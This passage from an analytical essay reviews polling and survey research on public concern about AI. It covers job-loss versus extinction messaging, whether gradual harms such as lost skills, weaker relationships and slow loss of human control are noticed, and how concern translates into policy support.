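A message can persuade more people than no message and still persuade fewer than another message would. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition on AI without reading a message, 15% after reading about extinction, and 20% after reading about jobs. An experiment that compares the extinction message with no message would find that it increases signatures by half. A MaxDiff test would probably rank it below the message about jobs. Johanna's experiment and the Harvard survey resemble the first comparison, and the test by Trippenbach and colleagues resembles the second.

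The message that wins a MaxDiff test may not be the one that changes the most minds. Most Americans are already concerned about AI replacing jobs, so many may pick a message about jobs because it expresses what they already think. Fewer people already believe extinction warnings, so those warnings have more room to change views. To compare the two properly, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a jobs message, an extinction message or no message, then count how many sign the same petition.

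The amount of explanation probably matters too. "AI could take your job" makes sense immediately, but most people need to hear how AI could end humanity before they take the risk seriously. The MaxDiff messages were short enough to compare four at a time, while Johanna's participants read a whole article and the Harvard audience listened for an hour. Bingaman and colleagues found a small effect from one sentence, which is consistent with this idea, but no experiment here varied only the length of an extinction warning.

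The studies also measured different outcomes. Those that favour extinction warnings mostly measured beliefs and support for policies, and Johanna found only small effects on what people intended to do next. Trippenbach and colleagues asked about action. There is therefore better evidence that extinction warnings change beliefs than that they lead people to act.

A persuasive message can also be false. ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, criticised the polling company Blue Rose Research in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) for testing a political advertisement with the line "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs". ITIF argued that the figure has no credible basis and is far above mainstream economic estimates. If the advertisement persuaded voters, that would show that an extreme claim about job loss can work, but not that a realistic one would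 work as well.

Campaigners can use both kinds of warning. Engagious recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face incident, and only then raising catastrophe and the case for regulation. In its first round of research, participants supported all six policies it tested, including incident reporting and a way to shut AI down in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

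## Whether the polls refute the claim that slow harms go unnoticed

High ratings for job loss and misinformation seem to refute the claim that slow harms don't alarm people. The argument goes like this:

1. According to the claim, harms that build up slowly don't alarm people.
2. Job loss and misinformation caused by AI build up slowly.
3. Polls show that both alarm people.
4. The claim is therefore false.

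The polls could refute only the strict claim that no slow harm ever alarms people. Someone who thinks slow harms usually get too little attention can accept job loss and misinformation as exceptions. The polls refute even the strict claim only if people had a gradual process in mind when they answered and their answers show alarm.

### Whether people picture a slow process

Suppose the agency that employs Dana, the invented translator, is replacing its staff with AI. It might dismiss everyone at once, or send each translator a little less work every month until they all quit. Only the gradual version is a slow harm, but in both cases Dana would answer "very concerned" to a poll question about job loss.

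No poll seems to have asked people which of the two they expect. The nearest evidence comes from Just Capital, a nonprofit that surveys Americans about how companies behave. In April, it reported that 30% of the public worried about significant layoffs because of AI (Just Capital, 2026). By the summer, it found people equally concerned about large-scale job loss and about fewer entry-level positions. A shortage of entry-level jobs can develop without anyone being fired, and a graduate who gets no reply to an application can't tell whether AI is the reason. So some of the worry about jobs seems to be about a gradual process.

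Questions with a time limit are less informative. Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) covers the next ten years, a period that could include either a sudden wave of layoffs or a long decline. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that American workers on average saw a 20% chance of losing their own job to generative AI within two years. That sounds more like fear of a layoff than of a slow decline, although the average would also be 20% if one worker in five felt certain and the rest saw no risk. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI development was moving too fast, but the harm from a fast-developing technology can still be gradual.

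For the Swedish survey *Under ytan* ("Beneath the surface"), the think tank Futurion and the Seismic Foundation asked 2,013 people from 12 to 20 March 2026 how AI would affect them personally over three periods. 20% expected a negative effect over the next one to two years, 29% over five to ten years, and 27% over 20 years or more. For the longest period, about the same share (28%) expected a positive effect. People who expect more harm later may be imagining harm that builds up gradually, but they could also be expecting a sudden event several years from now.

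Misinformation has the same ambiguity. A faked video on the night before an election is an event, whereas people lose trust in all video gradually. In the Swedish survey, 68% were extremely or moderately worried about deepfakes of politicians influencing elections, a worry that could be about either. Answers that Americans gave in their own words in June 2025 are a little clearer. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), 11% of those who explained why they rated AI's risks as high mentioned difficulty telling what is real, and 6% mentioned the spread of misinformation. The first group seems closer to describing a gradual loss of trust.

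The harms that worried Swedes most tend to have a specific victim or happen at a specific moment. Scam bots and sexualised deepfakes of children tied for first at 72%, followed by automated decisions in war at 69%. Mass unemployment worried 57%, and the poll described even that as the result of an AI "upheaval", which hardly suggests gradual change. Concern about job loss and misinformation is therefore probably not mainly about slow harms.

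### Lost skills and weaker relationships

The loss of writing skills or friendships through chatbot use is gradual on almost any reading, so it tests the claim that slow harms go unnoticed better than job loss does.

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reported the main results of the same June 2025 survey. In it, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% and 5%. On a separate question about concern, 51% were extremely or very concerned that people's ability to do things on their own would get worse. YouGov's figure for dependence on technology that month was almost identical, and loss of independent thinking came second in Anthropic's much larger survey. In August 2025, two-thirds of the 4,446 American adults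 in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that people would abandon relationships with each other for AI companions.

Some respondents described the harms as slow. One teacher listed curiosity, critical thinking and creativity among the "human traits that I believe AI is slowly taking over from us".

If people get used to each small change, those who use AI most should probably worry least. Adults under 30 use AI more than those aged 65 and over, yet Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of the younger group expected it to damage creative thinking, compared with 42% of the older group. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 people in which 48% of daily users were worried about AI, close to the 50% for all adults. However, Anthropic found that people who used AI at work every day were less worried than people who didn't.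 None of these surveys followed the same people as their use increased, so they can't show whether familiarity reduces worry.

### Gradual loss of control

Humans could also lose control gradually, as courts, banks and ministries let AI make more kinds of decisions each year. No national poll seems to have asked people how worried they are about this. Such a gap would not be surprising, since Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) was almost absent from them.

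Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) asked experts a similar question, and 56% of them did not expect AI systems in 2035 to let humans easily control most decisions made with the help of technology. But the canvass was informal and didn't include the public.

Survey questions about losing control tend to describe a sudden failure. Hou and colleagues, for example, asked people whether they agreed that humans might no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Someone who fears that officials will gradually rely on AI more until nobody dares overrule it might well disagree with that statement. Many people also seem to picture a sudden failure. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a notable share of the written answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

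The best available item, from the Clearer Thinking survey, describes AI "coming to control more and more functions and aspects of society" and leaving humans with less control over decisions and the future (Travis M., *What concerns people about AI?*). It ranked 7th of 16 concerns, six places above superintelligence, but the ratings may be too close to show that the gradual version worries people more than the sudden one. Its average rating was still above "somewhat concerned", which is some evidence that a slow loss of control worries people when a survey describes it to them.

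Larger surveys show that people oppose the end result. The Rutgers researchers found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. In Sweden, 68% were extremely or moderately worried about AI models making political decisions, and three in four thought AI should never make decisions without human oversight.

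People can object to AI taking control and still miss the steps that lead to it. In the Rutgers survey, 34% would let AI assist with hiring as long as it didn't make the final decision. If recruiters then approve whatever the AI recommends because checking takes time, the AI in effect makes the decision, even though no one chose to give it that control. The share of employed Americans using AI for work rose from 32% in late 2024 to 44%, and 31% said their job required it.

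There is some evidence that people notice even small steps once someone points them out. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment in which reading about beneficial government uses of AI increased people's feeling of losing control. But outside an experiment, an agency may never tell the people affected that it has started using AI.

### What people say without a list

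Whether any of this counts as alarm depends partly on whether people bring it up themselves. Pew's survey named some gradual harms and also let people explain in their own words why they rated AI's risks as high:

| Harm | When the survey named it | In people's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Less ability to do things unaided | 51% extremely or very concerned | 22% |
| Less creative thinking | 53% expected AI to make people worse | 1% |
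| Weaker relationships | 50% expected AI to make people worse | 2% |

The difference is very large for relationships. Half of all adults expected damage, but of the 57% who rated the risks as high, only 2% gave it as a reason. That is about 1% of all adults.

The columns aren't fully comparable. The written question asked for the *main* reason, so someone worried about friendships may have named another concern they considered worse. It also left out everyone who rated the risks as medium or low. The 22% covers answers about becoming dependent, thinking less or getting lazy, and some people who gave those answers may have had creativity in mind.

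The 22% may also overstate how many people would give that answer unprompted. In the published questionnaire, the question about people's ability to do things on their own comes shortly before the one about risks and could easily have suggested the answer. None of the published questions before the one about risks mentioned jobs, and only 9% gave job loss as their reason, although it was the leading answer in several other open-ended surveys. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, for example, job loss and economic disruption was by far the most common answer about how people expected AI to change things over five years, but only about one in five of those who answered raised it.

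In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,184 Americans, which gave them more room to answer than a single box on a form. The interviews started with what people would want to tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. The theme of relationships, emotional life and human skills scored 7.7 out of 10 for engagement, the highest score YouGov reported for any theme. This suggests that the theme matters a lot to people who raise it, but people can be engaged without being alarmed. One widower YouGov quoted on this theme had been using Google's Gemini as a kind of therapist and was pleasantly surprised by it. The average tone was still negative, at 3.7 out of 10.

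Work came up in 29% of the interviews, but YouGov's analysts thought many people had little to say about it beyond that it concerned them. All the participants had agreed to chat with an AI, so the people who most dislike the technology were probably missing.

An answer may also reflect someone's general view of AI more than their concern about a particular harm. Travis M. found that people who were more concerned about one of the 16 problems tended to be more concerned about all the others, and that a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. Some people who reported high concern about AI relationships may rarely think about the subject. But people who read long descriptions with frightening examples were hardly more concerned than those who read one-sentence definitions. If the wording were creating the worry, the longer descriptions should probably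 have created more of it.

How worried Swedes appear to be about AI depends on what a survey asks them to rate. "The use of artificial intelligence" ranked 15th of 19 problems facing society, yet majorities were extremely or moderately worried about 16 of 18 specific AI risks. Swedes may not think of AI as a problem in itself, even though they worry about what it could do. *AI blir vardag* ("AI becomes everyday life"; Weissenbilder, Wessman and Bergström, 2026) reported that a majority of Swedes in a 2025 national survey were *very* worried about false information from AI affecting democracies, the third-highest share of very worried people in the survey.

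### Whether worry grows with the harm

If people really notice a slow harm, their concern should increase as it builds up. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series on this. It gives the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
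| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nearly all the increase happened between December 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT was spreading and the extinction statement was in the news. Concern then stayed level for three years while AI became far more capable and more widely used. This roughly fits the claim that slow harms go unnoticed, since people reacted mainly to the sudden change.

However, the question does not measure how strong people's concern is. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and terrified by 2026 would have given the same answer both times. Narrower measures did rise. More people came to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the Rutgers researchers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in summer 2026. Pew's 2025 questions about skills and relationships, where the harms are most clearly gradual,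 had no earlier version to compare with.

### From worry to a response

Defenders of the claim can reply that it was always about how society responds. A harm can worry most people without ever creating enough pressure to make a government act. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research linking an issue's importance in policymaking to how highly the public ranks it among its concerns. AI ranks low in Sweden, as it did among American voters in The Argument's poll.

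Answers about personal use of AI support the same conclusion. In Pew's 2025 survey, 82% of adults were at least somewhat concerned about people losing the ability to do things on their own, and 73% were willing to let AI help with their daily tasks at least a little, so at least 55% gave both answers ($82 + 73 - 100$). Those answers could be consistent, since a little help may do no harm and respondents may have been worried about other people. But if everyone reasons that way, their concern won't slow the adoption of AI.

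The remedies people choose may also suit sudden harms better than slow ones. When Futurion let Swedes pick as many government measures as they liked, 50% chose making AI companies liable for damage and 47% chose a "kill switch" for emergencies. A liability claim needs a victim who can show what caused the damage, and a kill switch is useful only if someone can tell when to press it. Neither would help much with skills that people have gradually stopped practising. But Futurion's list had no measure aimed at skills or relationships, so the answers can't show whether people would have wanted one.

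Critics can fairly reply that extinction, the standard example of a sudden harm, prompts no more response than slow harms do. In The Argument's poll, few of the voters who expected AI to cause extinction ranked AI as a top issue, and extinction came last in the test of messages meant to make people act. If job loss or lost skills stayed off the political agenda because they happen slowly, a sudden catastrophe should have ranked higher. AI may instead rank low because rent and health care are more pressing.

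The YouGov interviews complicate this a little. Only 20% of participants raised long-term existential risk, but they mentioned it nearly six times each on average. That theme also covered weapons and shifts in power, and an interviewer that asks follow-up questions will produce repeat mentions. Still, by that measure, catastrophic risk held people's attention better than job loss did.

Defenders can also point out that extinction hasn't happened, so people have had no event to react to. It would be fairer to compare slow harms with sudden ones that have already occurred. Searches for "AI regulation" rose after the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, and news of the Hugging Face break-in made catastrophic risk seem plausible to people who had dismissed it. Both cases suggest that people react to events, but neither includes a slow harm of similar size for comparison. Researchers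 could test the claim by randomly assigning people to read about the same total damage, either as a single event or spread over ten years, and asking how urgently the government should act.

The polls contradict the claim that people don't notice or worry about slow harms. The best evidence is the concern about lost abilities, because that harm is gradual however people picture it. The polls don't refute the claim that slow harms get too weak a response, and they may not refute the claim that concern grows more slowly than the harms do. But they also don't show that slowness is the reason for either.
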